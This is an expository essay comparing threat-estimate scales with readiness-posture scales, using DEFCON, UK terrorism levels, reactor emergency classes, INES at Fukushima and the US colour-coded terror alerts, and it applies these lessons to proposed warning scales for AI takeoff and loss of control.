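# Threat Levels and Readiness Levels: Two Kinds of Warning Scale, and Which Kind an AI Takeoff Scale Should Be

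## What a warning level can mean

A warning scale is a short ordered set of levels, often about five, that officials use to tell other people about a danger without explaining everything they know. Governments and scientific agencies keep such scales for terrorism, war, volcanoes, epidemics and reactor accidents. Researchers have proposed similar scales for artificial intelligence (AI). Their designers must decide what the levels will mean, because existing scales use the same format to mean two different things.

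On 30 April 2026 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which assesses terrorist threats to the United Kingdom, raised the national threat level to "severe". This means that an attack is highly likely, according to the UK Government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026). Each of the five British levels is a claim about what terrorists will probably do. MI5's *Terrorism threat levels* defines them by the likelihood of an attack, from "low" (highly unlikely) to "critical" (highly likely in the near future).

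DEFCON 3 is the middle of the US military's five defense readiness conditions, which count down from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 at maximum readiness. A Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum, quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), defined it as a condition in which certain forces assume "an increased readiness posture above that of normal readiness". Someone who hears that US forces are at DEFCON 3 learns what the forces are doing, but can only guess how likely their commanders think a war is. Threat levels and readiness levels are easy to confuse. The same article calls DEFCON 4 a "threat level" just before it quotes the Joint Chiefs' description of it as a readiness posture.

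A British-style level is a threat-estimate level, defined by how likely or how severe someone judges a hazard to be. A DEFCON-style level is a preparedness-posture level, or posture level for short, defined by the actions or readiness it orders. Some schemes use a fused scale, a single set of levels that both describes the hazard and prescribes the response. For example, a river authority would be using a fused scale if it announced "level 3: flooding likely, leave the valley floor". Other schemes use paired scales, with one set of levels for the estimate, another for the posture, and a named owner for each. Paired scales need a mapping rule for getting from an estimate level to a posture level. The rule can be automatic, so that the posture changes whenever the estimate does, or discretionary, so that the posture's owner considers the estimate and then decides.

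UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006) lists three response levels (normal, heightened and exceptional) beside the five threat levels. Low and moderate threat correspond broadly to a normal response, substantial and severe to a heightened one, and critical to an exceptional one. But security practitioners in government and in some infrastructure sectors set the response at their own discretion, after weighing how vulnerable their sites are, and need not change it when the national threat level changes. On the 2006 table, a rise from substantial to severe, the step JTAC took in 2026, would leave the related response at heightened.

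### Three tests

A scale's name is a poor guide to whether it measures threat or readiness. A better test is what facts would change the level, who may change it, and what a change requires anyone to do.

An estimate should change only in response to evidence about the hazard. The 2006 British document lists four things that analysts weigh: the available intelligence, the terrorists' capability, their intentions, and how soon an attack might come. Cost is rightly not on the list. If airport searches became twice as expensive, an attack would be just as likely as before, so the threat level should stay the same. A posture, however, may change because of cost alone. Commanders may also lower readiness because crews are tired, or raise it to impress an adversary, without changing their view of the adversary's plans.

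JTAC sets the British threat level, and ministers are told of its decision. This suits an estimate, because holding office does not make a minister a better judge of fragmentary intelligence. A posture, by contrast, needs to be set by someone with authority over the people who will have to act. *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the DEFCONs as alert postures for use mainly between the Joint Chiefs and the commanders of the unified commands, which are large formations combining several services.

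Obligation is usually the quickest test to apply. A higher British threat level requires no specific response from the public, and security practitioners treat it as one input when deciding what protection they need. DEFCON 3 consists entirely of what it obliges forces to do, so if every unit stayed as it was, the forces would not be at DEFCON 3.

The tests can give conflicting answers, which shows that the scale is fused. The river authority's level 3 changes with hydrologists' evidence, as an estimate should, but it also triggers the evacuation of a valley. The hydrologist who sets it must either let the drawbacks of evacuating influence the forecast or order an evacuation without having weighed them.

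### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple model of how an estimate should lead to a posture. A decision-maker will suffer a loss L if some event happens, and can avoid that loss by paying a cost C beforehand. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to the early twentieth century and derives its rule in a few lines. Let p be the probability of the event. Somebody who protects pays C whether or not the event comes. Somebody who does nothing pays L if it comes and nothing if it does not, which on average is pL. Protection is therefore the cheaper policy when

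C < pL, that is, when p > C/L.

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is the cost of a protective action divided by the loss it would prevent. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The user should then act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

Suppose the river authority puts the chance of a flood at 5%, and a flood would cost a warehouse and a steelworks in the valley £100 million each. Doing nothing would then cost each of them £5 million on average. The warehouse can move its stock uphill for £1 million, a cost-to-loss ratio of 1%, so it should act. The steelworks would have to spend £20 million to shut down its furnaces, a ratio of 20%, so it should stay open and accept the risk. The two managers agree about the chance of a flood but should adopt different postures, so a fused scale that ordered everyone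 out at 5% would be right for the warehouse but wrong for the steelworks.

Ratios in real trades vary this much. Richardson collects published figures of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If there is a 5% chance of the weather they guard against, raisin growers should protect their crop, but road crews should not grit.

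He also measured how much users lose when a forecast doesn't account for these differences. He tested yes-or-no forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, issued five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. They covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 did no better than if they had known only how often it rains. When the Centre gave probabilities and each user acted at their own ratio, every user gained more than from the yes-or-no forecasts. A fused scale has the same weakness as a yes-or-no forecast because it gives everyone the same trigger.

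A threat-estimate level is coarser than a probability, so some users cannot decide from the level alone whether to act. If "level 3" means anything from 2% to 10%, the warehouse, with a ratio of 1%, should act, and the steelworks, with a ratio of 20%, should not. A neighbour with a ratio of 5% has to ask the forecaster for the probability.

The model is crude. Richardson notes that it needs consequences that can be expressed as numbers and assumes a decision-maker who cares only about average expense over the long run. The second limit matters more for catastrophes, because a government facing a disaster that can happen only once has no long run to average over, and may reasonably pay more than pL to remove the risk. Such caution lowers the probability at which the government should act, but different decision-makers will still have different thresholds.

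An observer who sees only what a manager does can infer only an upper or lower bound on the manager's estimate of the chance of a flood. Suppose the observer sees lorries carrying stock out of the warehouse, and knows that the warehouse's ratio is 1% and that its manager follows the rule. The observer can infer that the manager put the chance of a flood above 1%, but the estimate could have been 2% or 90%. Smoke from the steelworks likewise shows only that its manager put the chance below 20%. Nobody can work out the 5% from either observation, and an observer who does not know the ratios cannot infer even these bounds.

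A posture can also change while the estimate stays the same. If engineers find a way to protect the furnaces for £4 million, the ratio at the steelworks falls to 4% and it should act at once, even though the estimated flood risk is still 5%. A posture level therefore cannot be read as an estimate, because it can rise when the risk has not.

### Hazard before and after protective measures

Unlike a posture, an estimate of how likely a harm is can be ambiguous, because it may mean the likelihood without some protective measure or the likelihood with the measure in place. National-security analysts often treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) applies that scheme to AI. AI tools that cut the time, cost and expertise needed for a cyberattack increase the threat. A defender who repairs the weak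 points in a network reduces its vulnerability but leaves the attackers as capable as before.

Suppose the warehouse hires flood barriers for £1 million instead of moving its stock, and the barriers cut the chance of a ruinous flood from 5% to 0.5%. Both figures are correct, but if the manager applies the cost-loss rule to the 0.5%, which is below the ratio of 1%, the manager will send the barriers back and the chance will return to 5%. The manager should instead compare the risk with and without the barriers. They remove 4.5 percentage points of risk on £100 million, which is worth £4.5 million, for £1 million. Deciding whether to take a measure therefore requires an estimate of the risk without it, while a night watchman who wants to know whether he is safe in the building needs an estimate that includes the measures already taken.

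A scale that doesn't specify whether it rates a hazard before or after safeguards will mislead some readers. A low level might mean that the hazard is slight, or that it is grave and the safeguards are holding. Relaxing the safeguards would be dangerous only in the second case. Since some safeguards always exist, the people who run a scale should say which ones they take as given. The 2006 British scheme comes fairly close to doing so, because practitioners consider the vulnerability of sites when they set the response level, but it is not one of the factors behind the threat level. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale that rates the hazard after safeguards, since its top level applies when controls on an AI system have failed and corrective measures do not work. A very dangerous system that its operators still held in check would be rated lower.

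### AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. Each generation helps build a more capable successor, which can then speed up the research further.

An extreme takeoff is called an "intelligence explosion". *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes it as years of progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on research and development for the most advanced AI. Automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more, because AI systems can run as many parallel copies. The paper cites a report by the developer Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months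 earlier. But limits on hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent an explosion, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes in its account of the paper.

The case for a graded scale rests on that uncertainty and on the shortage of time. A government that waited for proof might lose its chance to act, a danger Olson (2026) put in his headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. The paper's signatories, who include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, want governments to draw up contingency plans before any acceleration starts. Such a plan needs agreed points at which its parts take effect, and levels are one way to name them. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors,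 whose scale covers the related danger that people lose control of AI systems, add that policymakers and developers lack a shared understanding of the risk. They also say that safeguards should grow in proportion to the risk before systems cross critical thresholds.

These proposals already mix the two kinds of level. *AI Development Readiness Condition (AI-DRC)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows DEFCON's name and its countdown from 5 to 1, but its tiers grade the progress of AI, so it gives an estimate the name of a posture. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite both the British threat levels and DEFCON as models for their own scale. They also write that even a 5% probability of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. Under the cost-loss rule, this amounts to claiming that giving it priority would cost less than a twentieth of the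 loss it would prevent. Readers could easily mistake the statement for an estimate that the worst case has a 5% chance of happening.

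## Military readiness and reactor emergencies, 1959 to 2011

### The DEFCON system

Until late 1959, each large command of the US military described readiness in its own terms. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that defended North America against air attack, had four numbered conditions of "increased readiness" between its normal and maximum states, and other commands had different lists. A declassified NORAD history of that year notes that so many directives could have caused "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". Smithsonian Magazine traces the reform to communication mix-ups during an air-defense exercise called Top Hand.

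The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a uniform set of defense conditions on 25 August 1959 and put it into force on 1 November. DEFCON 5 is the normal state. DEFCON 4 increases intelligence work and strengthens security, DEFCON 3 raises forces above normal readiness, DEFCON 2 raises them further, and DEFCON 1 is maximum readiness. None of the five descriptions in FAS's list mentions an enemy or the chance of a war.

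NORAD answered to Canada as well as the United States, so at first it kept its own conditions and matched them to the new DEFCON levels. Its increased-readiness conditions 1 and 2 counted as DEFCON 3, and conditions 3 and 4 as DEFCON 2. Each DEFCON level also had a separate name for exercises, such as "Cocked Pistol" for DEFCON 1. According to the hobby site *Encyclopedia of WW3*, these names kept people from mistaking a drill for a real alert.

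Above the five DEFCONs, the alert system has two emergency conditions that, unlike the DEFCONs, describe an enemy threat. A Defense Emergency means that a senior commander has confirmed a major attack on US forces overseas, on allied forces or on the United States. An Air Defense Emergency means that NORAD's commander considers an air or missile attack on North America probable, imminent or already under way. In either emergency, all other forces go to DEFCON 1 by definition. The system therefore has an automatic mapping rule for the most severe threats, when missiles may be in the air and nobody has time to deliberate, but someone has to choose the readiness level for lesser threats.

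In May 1960 the secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, moved US forces from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, walked out of a Paris summit over an American U-2 spy plane that had come down on a flight over the Soviet Union. *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, identifies this as the first use of the DEFCON system. According to *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022), officials were concerned that the Soviets might move against the United States or its European allies, and the step was "prudent". Gates raised readiness as a precaution because he could not rule out a danger, without any finding that it was present.

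A decision to raise NORAD's readiness could involve two governments. Under an agreement that took effect on 2 October 1959, a month before the DEFCONs came into force, the American and Canadian chiefs of staff would consult their political leaders before raising it in a period of international tension. They would also agree on whether to announce the change and how to word the announcement, and would tell each other about important exercises so that both governments could handle public comment. So both governments already expected outsiders to draw conclusions from a change in readiness.

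Commands can be at different readiness levels because each level describes what a particular force is doing. In October 1962 Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the long-range nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2. The other commands went to DEFCON 3, except for the US Air Forces in Europe. After the alert of October 1973, SAC and the continental air defense command returned to normal on 26 October, and most of European Command followed on 31 October. The Sixth Fleet, part of European Command, did not return to normal until 17 November. These differences make sense as orders to forces with different jobs, but they would be odd in an estimate of the chance of war with the Soviet Union, since it would have been the same war whichever force fought it.

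### The alerts of October 1962 and October 1973

After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy addressed the nation on 22 October 1962. SAC went to DEFCON 3 that day and soon afterwards to DEFCON 2, the highest level the US military has ever ordered. Accounts differ by up to two days on when SAC moved to DEFCON 2. The National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* puts the move within hours of the speech, FAS puts it on 23 October, and History in Pieces, in its notes to an Air Force film, puts it on 24 October.

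The readiness is better documented. By 24 October SAC had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready to strike Soviet targets with about 2,900 nuclear weapons. It kept 65 armed bombers in the air at all times, and half of the bomber force could take off within 15 minutes. Norris (2012) records that crews in the Pacific had loaded quick-reaction aircraft with nuclear weapons on 22 October.

Moscow could observe some of this directly. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, broadcast an unscrambled alert message on open radio channels, according to the history blog JFK+50's *We Stood Eyeball to Eyeball* (2015). SAC also dispersed B-47 bombers to public airfields such as Memphis Airport. The Soviet Union also raised its nuclear alert levels, though not as high as the United States did.

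On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. According to Norris, SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November and returned to its usual DEFCON 4 on 27 November, though FAS says it left DEFCON 2 on 15 November. Norris calls November less tense than October, although the removal of Soviet IL-28 bombers from Cuba was still a serious concern. Anyone who read DEFCON 2 as a measure of danger would have thought the second week of November was as dangerous as the day SAC's bombers first went up.

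The 1973 alert had a different purpose, which was to warn the Soviet Union against intervening in the Middle East. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October, and by 24 October Israeli forces had trapped Egypt's Third Army despite an agreed ceasefire. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Washington that the Soviet Union might send in peacekeepers on its own. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, and the National Security Council responded by ordering strategic forces to DEFCON 3. President Richard Nixon took no part in the decision.

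During the alert, B-52 bombers on Guam carried nuclear weapons, and 99.5% of US intercontinental missiles were on high alert, according to the National Security Archive. The US gave its allies no advance notice, and their representatives complained to Donald Rumsfeld, the US ambassador to NATO. The Electronic Intifada's *Kissinger gave green light for Israeli offensive violating 1973 cease-fire* lists declassified records of his meetings with them.

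Burr and Kimball write that the Soviet leaders were disconcerted but did not react. They also think that Brezhnev was bluffing and that Washington overreacted. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, finds "simply a case of bad crisis management" in newly declassified documents, rather than the Soviet attempt to subvert American influence that Americans had long perceived. If these historians are right, Moscow had not planned to intervene, so the absence of Soviet troops is little evidence of whether the DEFCON 3 alert worked.

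### Readiness as a signal

Loading bombers protects a country against a surprise attack, but a country would also load them before launching one. An adversary can see the bombers being loaded but not why, so it will treat a rise in readiness as a signal even when nobody meant to send one.

If the adversary raises its own readiness to be safe, analysts on the first side have real evidence of a greater threat and should raise their estimate. Their commanders may then go up another level. Both countries can end up in more danger, although every estimate was honest. The adversary may instead become frightened and back down, as Kissinger hoped in 1973. Both things seem to have happened in 1962. The Soviets raised their alert levels, and according to Burr and Kimball, the fear of an accident or a miscalculation at those levels pushed both leaders towards a settlement.

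The cost-loss rule takes the probability of harm as given, which works for floods. In a nuclear crisis, the protective action changes that probability, and the people ordering it may not know whether it raises or lowers the risk. State Department memos from 1959 record Canadian officials' growing anxiety, even in peacetime, that SAC flights carrying nuclear weapons over their country might set off a war.

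An estimate of the threat then depends on the posture. An analyst estimating on 24 October 1973 how likely the Soviets were to intervene would have needed to know whether US forces were about to go to DEFCON 3. An estimate that assumed they would stay at DEFCON 4 could have been correct when written and out of date by the next morning.

Nixon had used readiness as a signal before, when there was no crisis. In early October 1969 he secretly told the Pentagon to raise the alert levels of nuclear forces. SAC put its bombers on higher alert and later flew armed sorties of 18 hours over northern Alaska, while US warships carried out unusual manoeuvres to attract Moscow's attention. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret this as a message to Moscow and Hanoi that Nixon would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam. Burr and Kimball agree that he wanted to worry the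 Soviets into helping with the negotiations. The editors of the State Department's documentary history, however, found "no definitive explanation" in the record, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*.

Whatever its purpose, the 1969 alert brought no Soviet help. Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found it pointless or not credible because relations with Washington were not in crisis at the time. An observer needs a visible cause to make sense of a rise in readiness.

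A military can also raise its posture because its estimate of the threat is wrong. *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (Sagan, 1985) covers early warning systems as well as the Joint Chiefs, the secretary of defense and SAC in its treatment of alerts. In 1979 and 1980, false warnings of Soviet missile attacks led US strategic forces to take alert actions, which the Soviet government then had to interpret. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) documents Moscow's diplomatic reactions.

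### WATCHCON and DEFCON in Korea

Commanders who are unsure about an adversary often want to gather more intelligence before they prepare to fight. US and South Korean forces have separate scales for the two activities. WATCHCON, short for watch condition, covers intelligence and reconnaissance, and DEFCON covers combat readiness.

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 25 May 2009, fired six short-range missiles over that day and the next, and then announced that it was scrapping the armistice that had ended the Korean War. On 28 May the US-South Korean Combined Forces Command raised WATCHCON to level 2. Jung (2009), in *Allies Raise Surveillance Alert Level on N. Korea*, writes that this level denotes "vital indications of a security threat" and that the command had last raised its alertness in October 2006, after the North's first nuclear test. The allies would deploy more intelligence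 assets and step up reconnaissance flights and other surveillance. *S. Korea, US Upgrade Alert After NK Threat* (The Korea Times, 2009), which covered the same briefing, reported that DEFCON stayed at 4.

With a single scale, the allies would have had to either ignore a nuclear test or raise the readiness of their combat forces. Raising readiness would have sent a strong signal. Yang's *Former Commander Brooks' '2017 North Strike Plan'* describes issuing a DEFCON as the signal to prepare for a pre-emptive strike on the North. Increasing reconnaissance also sends a signal, particularly when a ministry announces it to the press, but it gives the North less reason to fear an attack.

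WATCHCON fuses a threat estimate with a readiness level for surveillance, and is used alongside a posture scale for combat forces. Jung's definition of level 2 is an estimate, but Herald K's *Watchcon stages* describes the system as measuring "reconnaissance posture", and says that level 2 allows the allies to make more use of RC-135 spy planes, Aegis destroyers and satellites. The fusion does little harm, because extra surveillance costs far less than mobilising an army and gives analysts better evidence for their next estimate. The same ministry spokesman announced both levels in 2009, so the two Korean scales separate kinds of action more clearly than they separate the people who decide on them.

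### Reactor emergency classes

Declaring an emergency at a nuclear power station does not make its pumps more likely to fail, whereas every military nuclear alert risks increasing the danger it responds to. This difference is one reason US reactors can use a fused scale, which combines threat and readiness levels.

The scale dates from after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its four classes, in rising order, are Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. It is based on NUREG-0654, a guidance document shared by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The NRC deliberately adopted a fused scale. Its *Emergency Classification* states that the classes group events both by their potential or actual effects and by the response actions that result, on and off the site.

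Plant staff classify an emergency using a chart of emergency action levels, which are instrument readings or plant conditions that engineers have matched to a class in advance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* explains the part of one such chart that covers electrical power, which a reactor needs for its essential systems even after it has shut down. The table below sets that example beside the responses described in the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* and the Florida Division of Emergency Management's *Nuclear Power Plants Emergency Classification Levels*.

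| Class | Condition in the power-loss example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Essential circuits have had no power from the grid for more than 15 minutes | Plant and off-site staff pay closer attention; the public need do nothing |
| Alert | Only one backup source of power is available | Staff go to the emergency facilities as a precaution; the public need do nothing |
| Site Area Emergency | The last backup source has failed as well | Sirens sound within ten miles, and residents turn to local radio and television for instructions |
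| General Emergency | The plant has gone without both grid and on-site power for a prolonged period | Officials will probably begin some form of protective action for the public |

None of the conditions in the middle column is a radiation measurement, so the class can rise while the fuel is still intact, which gives off-site agencies more time. The second row describes a precautionary activation much like Gates's in 1960. Staff take up their emergency posts in case things get worse, while the public is not in danger.

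Plant staff have 15 minutes from the first indications of an event to classify it and declare an emergency, according to the NRC. They then have another 15 minutes to notify the state and county authorities, so a state government should hear of a failing reactor within half an hour of the first signs. Staff must also notify the NRC as soon as possible, and within an hour of the declaration.

The river authority, whose flood scale combined forecast and response, had to choose between distorting its forecast and ordering an evacuation without considering the consequences. Reactor staff mostly avoid that choice because their triggers are measurable. Two engineers who see the same dead circuits should declare the same emergency class, and neither has to ask whether the declaration would be expensive or embarrassing. The company that runs the plant also reads the instruments and makes the declaration,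 so no second organisation has to agree first. With 15 minutes available, a committee meeting at every step to weigh the consequences would use up the warning time.

The weighing still has to happen, but it happens before an emergency. The NRC and FEMA evaluate the emergency plans of the state, local and tribal governments around each plant. Their guidance for doing so was most recently redrafted for public comment as *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2015). By the time an operator declares a Site Area Emergency, those governments have already accepted the actions that the declaration will trigger. Without such plans, declaring a level on a fused scale would call for actions that nobody was ready to carry out.

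The emergency class determines the response less strictly when the response is expensive or risky. Notifying a county, staffing an emergency centre and sounding a siren are cheap, and they follow almost automatically from the class. Evacuating tens of thousands of people is expensive and can itself hurt them, and whether it is wise depends on the weather and how quickly people can get out, as well as on the condition of the plant. A General Emergency therefore makes protective action likely but does not dictate which action to take. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, notes that state response directors can also extend some measures beyond the planning zones around a plant.

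### INES and the Fukushima evacuations

Countries voluntarily use a second nuclear scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), to tell the public how significant an event was for safety. Its highest level is 7. They rate an event after it has happened, by the consequences it had or could have had, so an INES rating describes severity and does not require any action.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The INES Scale* warns that the scale "is not an emergency classification system" and that nobody should base emergency actions on it. It explains that these decisions depend on factors such as the weather, population density and the capacity to evacuate, not all of which the INES method considers. It also says that officials should not work out a rating from the response, because a large evacuation may be sensible even when little radiation escapes. If they did,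 a government that responded cautiously would make its accidents look worse.

During the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the government ordered the first evacuation before there was any measured release to rate. An earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and about an hour later a tsunami came over the seawall and disabled all but one of the plant's generators. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03. At about 21:00 it ordered people within 1.9 miles (3 km) of the plant to leave, according to Atomic Archive's *Fukushima Daiichi*. Monitoring cars did not confirm a release of radioactive material until early the next morning, so waiting to rate the release would have delayed the evacuation by hours.

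The government then extended its orders as the accident worsened. A hydrogen explosion damaged the Unit 1 building at 15:36 on 12 March, and the government responded at 18:25 by widening the evacuation radius from 10 km to 20 km (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2013). On 15 March a further direction, reproduced in Scoop's *On the incident regarding Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Plant*, extended emergency measures to the area between 20 and 30 km from the plant.

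The ratings moved much more slowly. On 18 March a provisional assessment put the situation in Units 1 to 3 at level 5. Japan's nuclear safety agency raised the accident to level 7 only on 12 April, according to the chronology in Fukushima Medical University's *FUKUSHIMA Lives on the Line*. That was 31 days after the 20 km evacuation order. If the government had waited for a level 5 rating before ordering that evacuation, people would have stayed near the damaged reactors for six more days, or for another month if it had waited for level 7.

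On 11 April, a day before the final rating, the government had also designated new areas for evacuation beyond the 20 km circle. It chose areas where people would be highly likely to receive more than 20 millisieverts of radiation in the year after the accident. This criterion set a fixed threshold for action based on estimated future harm, and the government could apply it to individual districts. The level 7 rating described the accident as a whole, so a family could not have used it to decide whether to leave a particular district.

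Investigators need time to establish how serious an accident has been, so the delay did not make the rating wrong. A careful rating was more useful for that purpose than a hasty one. But someone who read INES as a live warning would have concluded on 12 April that the plant had just become far more dangerous, when the agency had reassessed a month-old accident.

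## Terrorism levels after 2001

### The American colour code

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government issued warnings about further attacks, and the public complained that they were too general to be useful. In March 2002 President George W. Bush replaced them with a five-colour scale, the Homeland Security Advisory System. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) gave each colour a claim about risk and a list of protective measures. Agencies were supposed to take the measures for the current level and for every level below it.

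| Level | Risk of terrorist attacks | Examples of measures for federal agencies to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Green (low) | Low | Train staff and assess sites for weak points |
| Blue (guarded) | General | Check links with command posts and update emergency procedures |
| Yellow (elevated) | Significant | Watch critical places more closely and coordinate plans with neighbouring jurisdictions |
| Orange (high) | High | Work with police or the National Guard, take extra precautions at public events or cancel them |
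| Red (severe) | Severe | Mobilise emergency teams, restrict transport and close public buildings |

The scale was fused, because a single colour gave both an estimate of the threat and a readiness posture. The attorney general chose the level until 2003, when the job passed to the secretary of homeland security. The choice depended on how credible, well corroborated, specific, imminent and grave the threat was. Civilian federal agencies then had to respond. The Congressional Research Service (2005) called their measures mandatory, but agency heads wrote their own, and the directive's lists were only suggestions. The whole system was voluntary for states, cities and companies. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank, nevertheless described the colours as "various levels of national preparedness".

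The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen studied the system's failure in their 2007 article *Color Bind*. They found that its designers drew on DEFCON and on existing terrorism warnings at the Defense and State Departments. The designers also planned to settle the responses in advance. Agencies and local officials would have twelve months to report what they would do at each colour, and the White House would then adjust the levels to produce the actions it wanted. But the agencies and localities were busy with more urgent work and never wrote the response protocols.

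Reactor operators can use a fused scale because the governments around each plant have already agreed what they will do. The terrorism scale had no such agreements behind it, and participants in national exercises in 2003 and 2005 were unsure what various agencies would do during a red alert. One state's plan for a red alert included closing its highways. A city in a neighbouring state planned to evacuate its residents into the first state if terrorists set off a radioactive "dirty bomb", but had not told officials there.

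The estimate was also hard to interpret. The directive defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its gravity, and did not explain what made a risk "significant" or "high". An orange alert could have meant that a small bomb was likely or that a nuclear one was conceivable. In 2002 the American Psychological Association suggested rating probability and gravity separately. A city applying the cost-loss rule would have needed a separate probability to combine with its own potential losses.

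### Nine years of yellow and orange

The government never used green or blue. It raised the whole country from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, for about 93 days in all. The dates come from *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The longest alert ran from 17 March to 16 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq.

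Later alerts covered only part of the economy. In August 2004 the government put financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington on orange, and in July 2005, after the London bombings, it put transport on orange. It used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain, after British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners. It then lowered aviation to orange. More than four years later, *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010), a Department of Homeland Security web page dated 2 November, still listed the country at yellow and all flights at orange.

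Orange alerts cost cities money, but nobody established how much. The US Conference of Mayors estimated in March 2003 that cities were spending an extra $69.5 million a week. GAO noted that only 145 of the Conference's 1,185 member cities had answered the survey, that they had received no guidance on what to count, and that nobody had checked their answers. A director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies put the national cost at $1 billion a week. He divided the money Congress appropriated for wartime security by the number of weeks the security operation lasted. However, appropriations are not the same as spending, and the operation included measures that an ordinary orange alert would not.

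Even official cost claims were uncertain. One state estimated that the March 2003 alert cost it and its localities $3.7 million, but could validate only $1.3 million. Among federal agencies that reported extra costs, the average daily cost ranged from about $190 to about $3.7 million.

The alerts changed what some organisations did, but more than half of the federal agencies that answered GAO said they had little to add because they always operated at high security. Of 40 states that described their response to the alert of December 2003, 16 mainly strengthened existing measures, 6 mainly introduced new ones, 5 mainly kept existing measures unchanged and 13 did a mixture. One local government took no measures because it had received no specific information about targets. Agencies and states that responded found that more than a few days at orange exhausted their security staff, which they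 called "code-orange alert fatigue".

*Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Klick and Tabarrok, 2005) found indirect evidence of extra policing in Washington during orange alerts. The effect of police on crime is hard to measure because places with more crime tend to hire more police. Orange alerts offered a way around this problem, since they gave the city a reason unrelated to ordinary crime to put more officers on the streets. The study compared crime on high-alert days with crime on other days over a 506-day period from March 2002 to July 2003.

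The city had about seven fewer crimes on a high-alert day, a fall of nearly 7%. Tourists might have stayed away and left thieves with fewer victims, but the fall was still about six crimes a day after controlling for midday Metro ridership. In the police district that includes the National Mall, where extra protection was most likely, crime fell by about 15%. The study had no daily count of officers and relied on police accounts of longer shifts and extra patrols. The fall around the Mall fits those accounts.

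Responses weakened as the alerts continued. Phoenix police put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not for later ones. Utah raised its own level with the first alert but stayed at yellow during later ones because they lacked specific information. In a 2003 national poll, 73% of people knew the current colour, but only 9% said an alert had changed their daily routine.

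### Why levels were easier to raise than to lower

Officials had an incentive to leave the threat level up. An official who lowered it just before an attack would take the blame, but one who left it up a month too long would probably escape blame, and cities would pay much of the overtime bill. According to Shapiro and Cohen, some scholars suspected that protecting officials from blame was one of the system's purposes.

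It was also hard to tell when a threat had passed. Officials told GAO that before lowering the level they considered whether the expected time of attack had passed and whether protective measures had reduced the threat. A quiet month could mean that there had been no plot, that guards had deterred one, or that the plotters were waiting. If guards had deterred an attack, the danger could return when they left.

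Staying at a high level made the next warning less believable. Shapiro and Cohen explain this using Bayes's rule, which gives the probability that a listener should assign to an attack after hearing an alert:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / P(alert).

Suppose a police chief thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack this month and that the government would issue an alert before 80% of attacks. If she also thinks the government issues alerts in only 5% of months without an attack, an alert should raise her estimate from 1% to about 14%. If the alerts keep coming and nothing happens, she may decide that the false-alarm rate is 40%. The same alert would then raise her estimate to only 2%. The chance that her city will be hit is smaller still, because it is one of many possible targets, so she may sensibly decide to cancel the police overtime planned for the alert.

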